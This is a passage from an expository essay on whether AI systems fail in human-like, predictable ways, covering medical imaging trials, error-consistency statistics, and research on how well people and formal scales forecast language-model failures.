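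Hospitals are now also trying large general-purpose models, which developers train on large collections of text or images and then adapt to many medical tasks. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that these models change the sources of uncertainty but don't remove it. A model's accuracy in a given clinic depends on its original training data, how developers adapted it, and how well the task matches what it learned. It can be hard to tell whether a test is external, since a general-purpose model may have trained on public images such as the NIH X-rays.

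### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence in favour of diagnostic AI comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual two radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. In the interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

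The trial has a much stronger design than the studies above. Those studies tested models on stored images, whereas the trial measured what happened to women in a working screening programme. It also assigned the women at random to each kind of reading, so differences between them cannot easily explain the result.

The two percentages need some care, though. Each is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which are the ones diagnosed between screenings. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppose that the two groups are the same size and that the group without AI has 100 cancers in all. The percentages then imply roughly these numbers:

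| | Found at screening | Found between screenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| Radiologists with AI | 95 | 23 | 118 |

The higher detection rate therefore comes mostly from about 21 extra cancers found at screening, and only slightly from the 3 fewer that appeared later. Two similar groups of women should have about the same number of cancers, so most of the net 18 extra must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light after the trial's follow-up or would never have caused trouble. Early detection may save lives in the first case but leads to needless treatment in the second. Later screening rounds should help show how many there were of each.

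The trial shows other countries that AI-supported screening can work well, but it is only one test, in one programme, of whether such a system transfers to new conditions. Sweden screens women every 18 months to two years and normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. Britain screens every three years. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads the images, so AI would be compared with a different standard there. Equipment and patients also differ between countries. A country with similar equipment and two readers could reasonably expect similar results, but should still check them on its own images first.

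The trial also tested radiologists and software working together. A radiologist could have overruled the software if it had misread an unusual image. The result is therefore good evidence for using the two together, but weaker evidence about how the software would perform alone on unfamiliar images.

### Do doctors lose accuracy when they move?

A doctor who changes hospitals also meets new equipment, new patients and new ways of keeping records. Some evidence from surgery suggests that such a change matters. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of recent operations there, but not significantly with operations done elsewhere. Part of what looks like a surgeon's own skill may come from working with a familiar team in a familiar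 operating theatre. Reading a scan depends less on a team, so radiologists may keep more of their skill when they move.

The breast-mass study suggests one way a radiologist would appear to get worse at a new hospital. The models also had to classify the edge of each mass, for instance as smooth or spiky. Their average AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 at Duke and only 0.63 to 0.68 at Emory. Radiologists often disagree about edges, and the models had learned the judgements of one person at Duke. If that person had moved to Emory and we had marked their answers against their new colleagues' labels, their score would probably have fallen too. Biopsies settle whether a mass is malignant, so the fall of 0.12 on that question is harder to explain by disagreement between radiologists.

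To compare people and machines fairly, we would have to test both on the same move:

extra loss for the machine = (machine at home − machine away) − (doctors at home − doctors away)

Studies often measure how a model's performance changes at new hospitals without measuring how radiologists' performance changes. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.925 on its internal test to 0.839 and 0.798 on two outside sets. On the internal test, the model classified 77.0 percent of the X-rays correctly, and seven radiologists averaged 52.4 percent. To find how much more accuracy the model lost than the radiologists, we would also need the radiologists' accuracy on the outside sets. The Zech, DeGrave and Moffett studies also tested only models on the new hospitals' images.

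A fall in a model's accuracy is hard to interpret without the doctors' accuracy on the same cases. Emory's breast masses may have been harder to judge, as the photos in ImageNetV2 were slightly harder than the originals, and Duke's radiologists might have lost as much accuracy on them. The shortcut studies are better evidence that machines fail differently from doctors, because they changed one thing that no competent radiologist would use, such as the letter in the corner of an X-ray. A different letter would not move a radiologist from ruling out COVID-19 to thinking it as likely as not.

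## Do people and neural networks make the same errors?

A radiologist and a machine that each miss a quarter of cancers might miss the same ones or entirely different ones. We have to compare their answers patient by patient to find out, because their accuracies don't show which cancers each one missed. This comparison directly tests premise 3, that machine errors need not follow human patterns.

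Most of the evidence comes from image recognition, because researchers can easily show people and networks the same pictures. Some recent networks are more accurate than people on distorted pictures, such as those in LAION-C, but they could still fail on pictures that people find easy.

### Counting shared errors

For this purpose, two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two good observers will agree on most pictures whatever their methods, simply because both are usually right. Error consistency corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

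κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person gets 80 percent of pictures right and a network gets 75 percent. With unrelated errors, both would be right on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent of pictures and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 percent, so expected agreement is 0.65. If they actually agree on 80 percent of pictures, then

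κ = (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.43

A kappa of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that they share no more errors than chance would produce. A negative kappa means that each tends to succeed where the other fails. For 200 pictures, the example looks like this:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 135 | 25 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 25 |

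The network fails on 25 percent of all pictures, but on 62.5 percent (25 of 40) of those the person got wrong. So knowing where this person failed would help a lot in predicting where the network will fail.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer another way to interpret kappa. If two observers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result on some share of the pictures and otherwise succeeds or fails at random, kappa equals the share copied.

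Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answers were given. If a person mistakes a dog for a cat and a network mistakes it for an oven, they count as agreeing because both are wrong, so a network could have a high kappa with people and still make bizarre mistakes. Klein and colleagues mention a variant that Goel and colleagues designed for language models, which compares the answers themselves.

### The first comparisons

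*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied this measure to 16 networks trained on ImageNet. The human results came from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

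On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network built to resemble the brain's visual system, had a kappa of 0.07 with people and 0.71 with ResNet-50, so it failed on much the same pictures as an ordinary network. On all three kinds of altered picture, networks shared more errors with each other than people did with each other.

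A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures and collected more than 85,000 human answers. By then the best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on five sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, but not on the other twelve, which included rotated and noisy pictures.

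More training data often helped but was not enough by itself. CLIP came close to people on several measures. Noisy Student, trained on a comparable number of images, was more accurate than people overall but shared few of their errors.

Most of the models still failed on the same pictures as each other. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. In support, they found that two different networks trained on the same data shared more errors than two copies of one network trained on very different data. If they are right, networks with similar training are a better reference class for a new network than people are, and a tester could learn a lot about where the new network will fail from where those networks failed.

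This is compatible with the finding that the 50 copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to about half of the photos in ObjectNet, because kappa counts two different wrong answers to the same photo as agreement. Someone who knew that one copy had failed on a photo might correctly forecast that another would fail, without knowing what it would answer.

### How reliable is the gap?

Researchers have not always reported margins of error for kappa, even though a few pictures can change it a lot. Klein and colleagues estimated the margins for the 2021 results by repeatedly resampling the data and recalculating every model's kappa. No model's margin was clearly separate from those of the models ranked next to it. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain, any of the top ten models by error consistency might truly have ranked second. But people still shared more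 errors with each other than with the models.

Klein and colleagues recommend that future studies show each observer at least 1,000 pictures that are hard enough to keep accuracy near 75 percent. Even with 400 pictures, a 95 percent confidence interval for kappa can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in 2021.

Part of that gap comes from the measure. Kappa can reach 1 only if both observers are equally accurate, since otherwise one gets some pictures right that the other gets wrong. In the 2021 data, people's accuracies were closer to each other's than to the models', which would have made kappa higher between people even if the models tended to fail on the same pictures. The table shows the highest possible kappa between a machine and a person who gets 72 percent of pictures right.

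| Machine's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 85% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

These figures assume that the machine fails only on pictures the person also got wrong. Even so, kappa falls to 0.05 when the machine is 99 percent accurate, and at 100 percent the machine has no errors to compare.

A low kappa is therefore not evidence that a very accurate machine makes errors unlike people's. A more useful measure for such a machine is the share of its few errors that fall on cases people also get wrong. Kappa is most informative when both the person and the machine fail fairly often, but nobody would want a car or a diagnostic system to operate in conditions where failures are that common.

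### Blurring the pictures

The people and networks in these experiments saw the same pictures but received different information. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, too short to register much fine detail, while the networks received every pixel. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) reduced this difference by blurring the pictures before giving them to the networks, in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*.

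The main result comes from a large public version of CLIP that was not retrained. Blurring raised its average kappa with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people. Blurring also made the network respond more to shape. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, when the network chose either one, it chose the shape 96 percent of the time with blurring, up from 60 percent without it. People also chose the shape 96 percent of the time.

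So more than half of this network's gap seems to have come from the detail it received rather than from how it processed that detail. Firestone wants researchers to remove this sort of obstacle before they compare people with machines. Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur that gave the best result on these same pictures, which could have inflated that result. But a filter based on measurements of human eyesight worked almost as well, with a kappa of 0.365, so the choice probably made little difference.

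Blurring also lowered the network's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, the same as the average person's. That closer match in accuracy may account for some of the rise in kappa. A developer is unlikely to blur a car's cameras to make its errors more like a person's, because the car would then make more errors. The original kappa of 0.28 is the relevant figure for anyone who has to rely on the network without blurring.

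The human figure of 0.43 also depends on the short viewing time. Wolff and colleagues expect that people given longer to look would make fewer errors, and that a larger share of those errors would be random slips, such as lapses of attention. Two people might then have fewer errors in common, which would make other people's errors less useful for predicting a given person's.

### Silhouettes and newer models

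Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 comparison. The ten people in the original experiment had named 71.9 percent of these silhouettes correctly. Of the 45 models, 34 did better, but for about two-thirds of those 34 the margin of error includes the human average.

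The average kappa between two people was 0.489. Four models exceeded it: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). The other 30 models that were more accurate than people had lower kappas, with a median of 78 percent of the human figure.

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other without its errors being more humanlike than theirs. Kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, partly because everyone makes some errors that few others make. A model that fails only on the silhouettes most people get wrong will agree with the group better than two individuals typically agree with each other. One of the ten people had a kappa of 0.616 with the other nine as a group, so even the top model was within the human range.

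Newer models did not always make more human-like errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored 0.329 and 0.389, well below Claude Opus 4.6, although they were slightly more accurate. Some of this drop may be chance, because the test used only 80 silhouettes and Klein and colleagues recommend 1,000 pictures. But the drop is still a reason not to assume that one version's resemblance to people will carry over to the next.

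### What radiologists and networks rely on

In medicine, researchers have also used blur to find out which features people and networks depend on. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, gave ten radiologists and five networks 720 mammogram exams, using the original images and eight strengths of blur. Each radiologist read each exam once, at a randomly chosen strength, while the networks read every exam at every strength. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how the radiologists would have done at the strengths they had not seen. They compared how each group's answers changed as the blur increased, and did not calculate kappa.

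The result depended on the type of cancer. Some cancers appear as microcalcifications, tiny white specks of calcium. Blur made both the radiologists and the networks worse at detecting these, so the test couldn't show whether they relied on different features. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blur hardly affected the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less accurate. The networks evidently relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not need.

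Much of that detail was in places the radiologists would not have considered important. Seven radiologists marked the most suspicious areas on 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those areas harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image.

When Makino and colleagues analysed both types of cancer together, the difference between radiologists and networks disappeared. Someone who saw only a single average could therefore have concluded that radiologists and networks were working in the same way.

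After training on blurred images, the networks could distinguish soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The blurred images therefore still contained enough information to make this distinction, but the original networks had not learned to rely on it. The size of these effects is uncertain because the exams included only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, though a second network design gave similar results.

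### Cancers that only one of them found

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial AI system with radiologists' original readings at a hospital in Seoul. The study included 454 women who had had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other.

| | AI found the cancer | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
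| Radiologist found it | 205 | 38 |
| Radiologist missed it | 66 | 145 |

These counts give a kappa of about 0.54, close to the figures for the most human-like models on silhouettes. But without a second radiologist's reading of the same mammograms, we can't tell whether two radiologists would have shared more errors than that.

Of the 38 cancers that only radiologists found, 68 percent were in women who had kept the first breast after surgery, compared with 41 percent of the 66 that only the AI found. Jung and colleagues suggest that radiologists may be better at recognising the changes that such surgery leaves. Another possibility is that radiologists gained more than the AI from comparing the two breasts, since women who had had a mastectomy had images of only one.

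A smaller European study, *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025), analysed 26 cancers on which AI and people disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for the 11 that people missed. When 14 other radiologists examined the images, they rated the cancers missed by people as very likely malignant more often than those missed by the AI. The researchers think that people had mostly overlooked the cancers they missed, whereas the AI had often given the ones it missed a suspicion score too low to count.

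The evidence that AI misses small cancers and people miss large ones is weak. Ten of the 11 cancers that people missed came from one centre, in Padua. A cancer could count as missed by people even if just one reader had judged it harmless. This study and the one in Seoul also tested software from one company, Lunit, so other systems may miss different cancers.

Larger studies could settle this, but they rarely describe which cancers the AI missed. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven studies covering 447,676 screening exams. Most of the studies reported AI errors only as numbers of misses and false alarms. Doctors can use those numbers to estimate how often the software fails, but they also need to know what the missed cancers looked like to anticipate which patients it will fail.

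### Shared errors without a shared method

The older networks' kappas of around 0.07 with people strongly support premise 3, at least for pictures that mix shape and texture. The support is weaker for newer models, some of which share about as many errors with people as people share with each other. This overlap doesn't by itself show that these models recognise objects as people do, or that they will fail as people do in new conditions.

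Similar errors don't prove that two observers use the same method, although observers who use the same method should make similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that two different methods can produce identical results. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, sort a list through different steps but end with the same list.

Much of the apparent similarity between the AI's and the radiologists' errors in Seoul could come from cancers that nobody could have seen on a mammogram. Both missed 145 cancers, which doctors found by other means, such as ultrasound or MRI. Some of these probably left no visible trace on the mammogram. If that was true of 100 of them (an invented figure), excluding those 100 would lower kappa from 0.54 to 0.27 for the remaining 354 cancers.

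Similar errors on one task also don't guarantee similar behaviour on another, even when both tasks involve recognising everyday objects. Athreya and Malladi showed the models photos of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6, whose errors on silhouettes were the most human-like, chose the same object as most people only 40 percent of the time. A model that always chose the object in the same position could have scored 39 percent.

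### People and machines as checks on each other

The same difference that makes a machine's errors harder to forecast can make the machine a better second reader. If two readers have accuracies *p* and *q*, the share of cases that both get wrong is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + ½ · κ · (1 − expected agreement)

The first term is the share of cases both readers would get wrong if their errors were unrelated, and the second is the increase from shared errors. Suppose each reader is right 72 percent of the time. With a kappa of 0.43, the value for two people in the blurring study, both are wrong on 16.5 percent of cases. This falls to 13.5 percent with a kappa of 0.28, the value for people and the unblurred network, and rises to 22 percent with 0.71, the value for CORnet-S and ResNet-50. A network would therefore be a slightly better check on a person than another equally accurate person, but a poor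 check on another network with similar training.

Avoiding shared errors helps only if someone can tell which reader is right when they disagree. In Seoul, the radiologists and the AI together found 309 of the 454 cancers, while the radiologists alone found 243. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have found about 369 together. But the AI also raised false alarms for 28 of 454 similar women without a new cancer, and radiologists had correctly cleared 25 of those 28.

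Half of the women in that comparison had cancer, a far higher share than among women who come for a routine check. Jung and colleagues cite a yearly risk of 0.3 to 1 percent for women who have had breast cancer before. If 5 in every 1,000 women have a new cancer, following up everything the AI flags would find about 0.7 more cancers per 1,000 women. It would also raise about 55 more false alarms, or roughly 75 for each extra cancer. Radiologists could take a second look at the flagged images and dismiss many of the false alarms, but they might also dismiss some of the extra cancers, because radiologists had already missed those once.

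## Can people predict where a machine will fail?

The argument about licences claims both that machines make errors people would not make and that nobody can tell in advance where those errors will occur. A pocket calculator shows that the first claim can be true without the second. It is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless at everything else, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish alignment, which is how well a tool's successes and failures match what users expected beforehand, from clarity, which is how sure users are of what it can do. Alignment makes a tool quicker to learn, but users can also reach clarity through long experience or because the pattern of failures is easy to notice.

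Kappa measures to what extent machines and people fail on the same cases. Trust in a machine under new conditions depends more on whether people can predict its failures, even if those failures look odd.

### Scattered mistakes and false confidence

Schneier and Sanders write that language models' mistakes are not clustered around particular topics and are stated with full confidence. They say a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

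The claim about clustering fits the evidence poorly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on 16,108 questions and found that success generally fell as questions demanded more reasoning, knowledge or attention. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same project, a model can score above 90 percent on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15 percent on demanding ones.

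Errors can also cluster by type. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot false definitions of technical terms. Every model missed the same 69, of which 62 had a structural fault. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The suggested explanation is that the reasoning models knew enough to fill in whatever the definition left out, and so overlooked the omission. Anyone who knows this can expect such a model to have trouble finding gaps in a contract.

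However, questions that are hard for a model may not be hard for people. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives the example of a Japanese quiz question that 67 percent of people answered correctly but GPT-4o often missed. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and models tended to fail on similar everyday reasoning problems. But GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which got 87 and 90 percent right compared with 71 percent for people, matched the human pattern less closely than some weaker models.

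The claim about confidence has held up better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. All were overconfident, but most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. A user who knew that a model was right 70 percent of the time when it claimed 90 percent could adjust for the overconfidence.

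### How people generalise from one answer

People often decide what to ask a language model based on a few of its earlier answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for how people form expectations about other questions from those answers.

To measure it, they showed people a question *x* and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question, *x*′, and asked for a new estimate of the first. If *b* is the person's estimate, the generalisation is the change:

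Δ = *b*(*x* | *x*′) − *b*(*x*)

The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and mathematics to logic puzzles. The survey did not name the model. For most randomly chosen pairs, people's estimates did not change. The researchers therefore used BERT, a small language model, to find pairs more likely to change them, and collected 18,972 responses in all. BERT could then predict whether a new pair would change people's estimates, with an AUC of 0.81. Its predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

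These generalisations can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees A fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic and gets only correct answers. A user who sees B solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If the three come up equally often, a third of B's answers will be wrong.

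Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring people's expectations against the models' answers. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

*y* · *b* + α · (1 − *y*) · (1 − *b*)

α sets how much weight wrong answers get. A value of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever success seemed more likely than not, and 99 suits someone who would want to be 99 percent sure of success. On a scale where perfect expectations score 1, GPT-4 had the highest score at α = 1 (0.569) and the lowest at α = 99 (0.379). Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392 at α = 99.

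Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this is thin. Nobody in the study chose questions for GPT-4, and the study used BERT to predict people's expectations. With α at 99, the score is almost entirely the average of 1 − *b* over the questions a model got wrong, so the scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 a 62 or 63 percent chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61 percent. The researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions per model, so that gap could be due to chance. The predictions are also of first impressions, based on one earlier answer, and regular users may do better.

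### Expecting machines to struggle where people do

Later experiments suggest that when people don't know how a machine will behave, they rely on what they know about people. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

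Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied how people predict an early version of ChatGPT's results on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82 percent of them right, compared with 67 percent for people, and its errors were unrelated to how many people failed each problem. Other participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard, though this effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a person's results.

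People who think this way infer a lot from a strange mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real answers in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Both answers are useless, but the second is harder to imagine from a person. After seeing the more reasonable kind of error, 49 percent of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the stranger kind. Most of the chatbot's answers were in fact very useful.

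Anthis and colleagues did not find this aversion. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Bids were about a cent lower when the failures were on simple diagrams, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that both patterns were equally easy to notice, and that people may accept a pattern of failure unlike a human's if they can see what it is. The experiment did not test that directly, because it varied how human the pattern was but not how easy it was to learn.

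### Right definitions, wrong examples

An exam written for people can miss misunderstandings that only models have, unless the examiner knows about them and adds questions to catch them. Two results from the Potemkin paper by Mancoridis and colleagues suggest that this would have been difficult with the models of the time. When the researchers required correct answers to several extra questions as well as a correct definition, the models that passed did only slightly better on further questions about the same concept. The researchers also asked each model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answer about 32 percent of the time. An examiner can tell from a few poems that a student thinks haikus run 5-8-5, but a model that contradicts itself has no single wrong belief to find.

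OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, contradicted itself only about 1.5 percent of the time, so not all language models had the problem even then.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues never gave people the same tasks. The lack of a human comparison is the most serious gap in their paper. They give examples of mistakes that they say nobody who understood the concept would make, but examples can't show how often people make similar ones. The results are good evidence that a model can define a concept and misapply it, but much weaker evidence that people do so less often.

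The post also says the paper inflates its error rates by doubling them. Doubling gives random guessing on a yes-or-no question an error rate of 100 percent, which is a reasonable convention but easy to misread. The post rightly undoes the doubling by halving the rates for classifying examples and for self-contradiction. But it also halves the 40 percent failure rates for writing and editing examples, which the researchers had not doubled.

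In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, contradict themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single example they had produced, but 0.60 when they judged a list of examples. Consistency varied widely between models, and their ordinary benchmark scores did not explain the variation.

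Across ten models, the more consistent ones repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, though this correlation may not hold for other models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes about it, so a doctor could not use consistency to find that model's weak spots.

### Forecasting failures from what a question demands

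Zhou and colleagues have a more promising way to find a model's weak spots. They wrote scales for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding what other people believe. A language model used the scales to rate every question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right.

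In a simplified version with four scales, suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2. Comparing the scales also shows why the model would fail, which an overall score can't.

For their actual forecasts, the researchers trained a separate statistical program on each model's past results. They tested each program on questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks, and finally whole benchmarks, that it had no results for. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher forecast than one it gets wrong. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

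| Forecasts for | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Average, using the question's text instead of its demands | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Someone who knew only a model's overall score would give every question the same forecast, which would result in an AUC of 0.5. Microsoft's summary reports about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. But in the 2025 paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUC on familiar tasks, which is a different measure in an easier setting.

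Suppose a model gets 84 percent of questions right, as o1 does, and a user withholds the fifth of questions with the highest forecast chance of error. If the forecasts for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 means that the user avoids about 62 percent of the model's errors, and the error rate on the remaining questions falls from 16 percent to about 8. With an AUC of 0.71, the user avoids about 41 percent of the errors, and the rate falls only to about 12. Withholding questions at random would avoid 20 percent of the errors and leave the rate at 16.

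The forecasts still work under a distribution shift, but less well, and in this study they worsened fastest for the reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because their questions covered too few combinations of demands and included too few very hard ones to show where the best models fail. If they are right, a larger set of questions would help. All the questions were text, so the method is untested on anything like driving.

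People who know a subject well enough can sometimes predict where a machine will fail without using a formal scale. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments, and human experts rated how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on predictions that experts had rated easier and more feasible, but the models' own ratings were poor predictors of their accuracy.

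There is also some evidence that stronger models are easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses some of a model's answers to infer the probability it assigns to something, then uses that probability to predict its other answers and decisions. The method ranked the responses of highly capable models correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and did much worse for weaker ones. Users can plan for a decision they can predict, even if it is wrong.

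### Does experience teach users where a model fails?

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as an economic question. A model that is very good on average may still be hard to use productively if users can't find out which tasks it does reliably.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people could learn through practice where an AI fails. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the problems that people find easy and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. The best policy was therefore to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55 percent of participants ended up with this policy and 34 percent gave the AI everything.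 When the researchers presented the same AI as a neutral "black box", 73 percent ended up with the best policy and 15 percent gave the AI everything.

The rest had little evidence to learn from and little to gain by learning, so it would be unfair to call them slow learners. A participant who divided the 30 easy problems evenly would have seen 15 results from people and 15 from the AI. The difference measured from those results has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, larger than the real difference of 12. In the final round of 20 problems, assigning every problem to the AI would produce 13.2 successes on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. Still, both groups had the same evidence, and the group with the less human-looking AI used it better. The difference between the groups is only just statistically significant, with fewer than 60 people in each.

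An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), suggests one reason such learning is slow. People expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, and they kept expecting this despite contrary evidence. That assumption can mislead people about a machine, even though it is sensible when judging a new driver.

Researchers seem not to have tested directly whether updates undo what users have learned, but it is easy to see how they could. Suppose that a model gets 30 percent of tables wrong and 2 percent of everything else, and that tables make up a fifth of an accountant's work. The accountant learns to check every table and catches all the errors there, so the errors that slip through amount to

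0.8 × 2% = 1.6%

of all tasks. An update then cuts the error rate on tables to 2 percent but raises it to 5 percent on everything else. The model's overall error rate falls from 7.6 to 4.4 percent. But if the accountant goes on checking only the tables, the errors that slip through rise to

0.8 × 5% = 4%

The accountant's work has become worse even though the model has become better. These numbers are invented, but real models differ in this way. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training it to reason step by step improved its logic. A company that replaced a large model with a small reasoning model could therefore get better answers to logic problems but worse answers to factual questions.

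A developer could reduce the problem by testing each new version on the same rated questions and telling users which abilities had gotten worse. The accountant would then know to check more than the tables, if the questions included work like the accountant's.

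## Recognising unfamiliar conditions

The accountant would not need to learn where a model fails if the model reliably flagged its doubtful answers. Likewise, a car that can't drive in thick fog is brittle, but if it detects the fog in time and pulls over, its passengers are delayed but unhurt. Koopman argues for trusting a 16-year-old largely because he expects a person to slow down when a situation stops making sense.

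Suppose a system has a probability *p* of being right, a mistake costs *C*, and stopping to ask for help costs *r*. Going ahead costs (1 − *p*) · *C* on average, so the system should stop and ask whenever

*p* < 1 − *r*/*C*

If a mistake is 100 times as bad as asking, the system should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 99 percent. This rule is easy to program, but it works only if the system's estimate of that probability is about right.

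### Wrong with 99.9994 percent confidence

An image classifier usually converts its internal scores into percentages that add up to 100, and its confidence is the highest of them. For a network that sorts cats from dogs,

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

where *z* is the cat score minus the dog score. Suppose the network has learned to go by how pointed the shapes at the top of the picture are. Call this *t*, with 0 for a typical dog's floppy ears and 1 for a typical cat's pointed ones, and let *z* = 8(*t* − 0.5). A typical cat then gets a *z* of 4 and a confidence of 98 percent.

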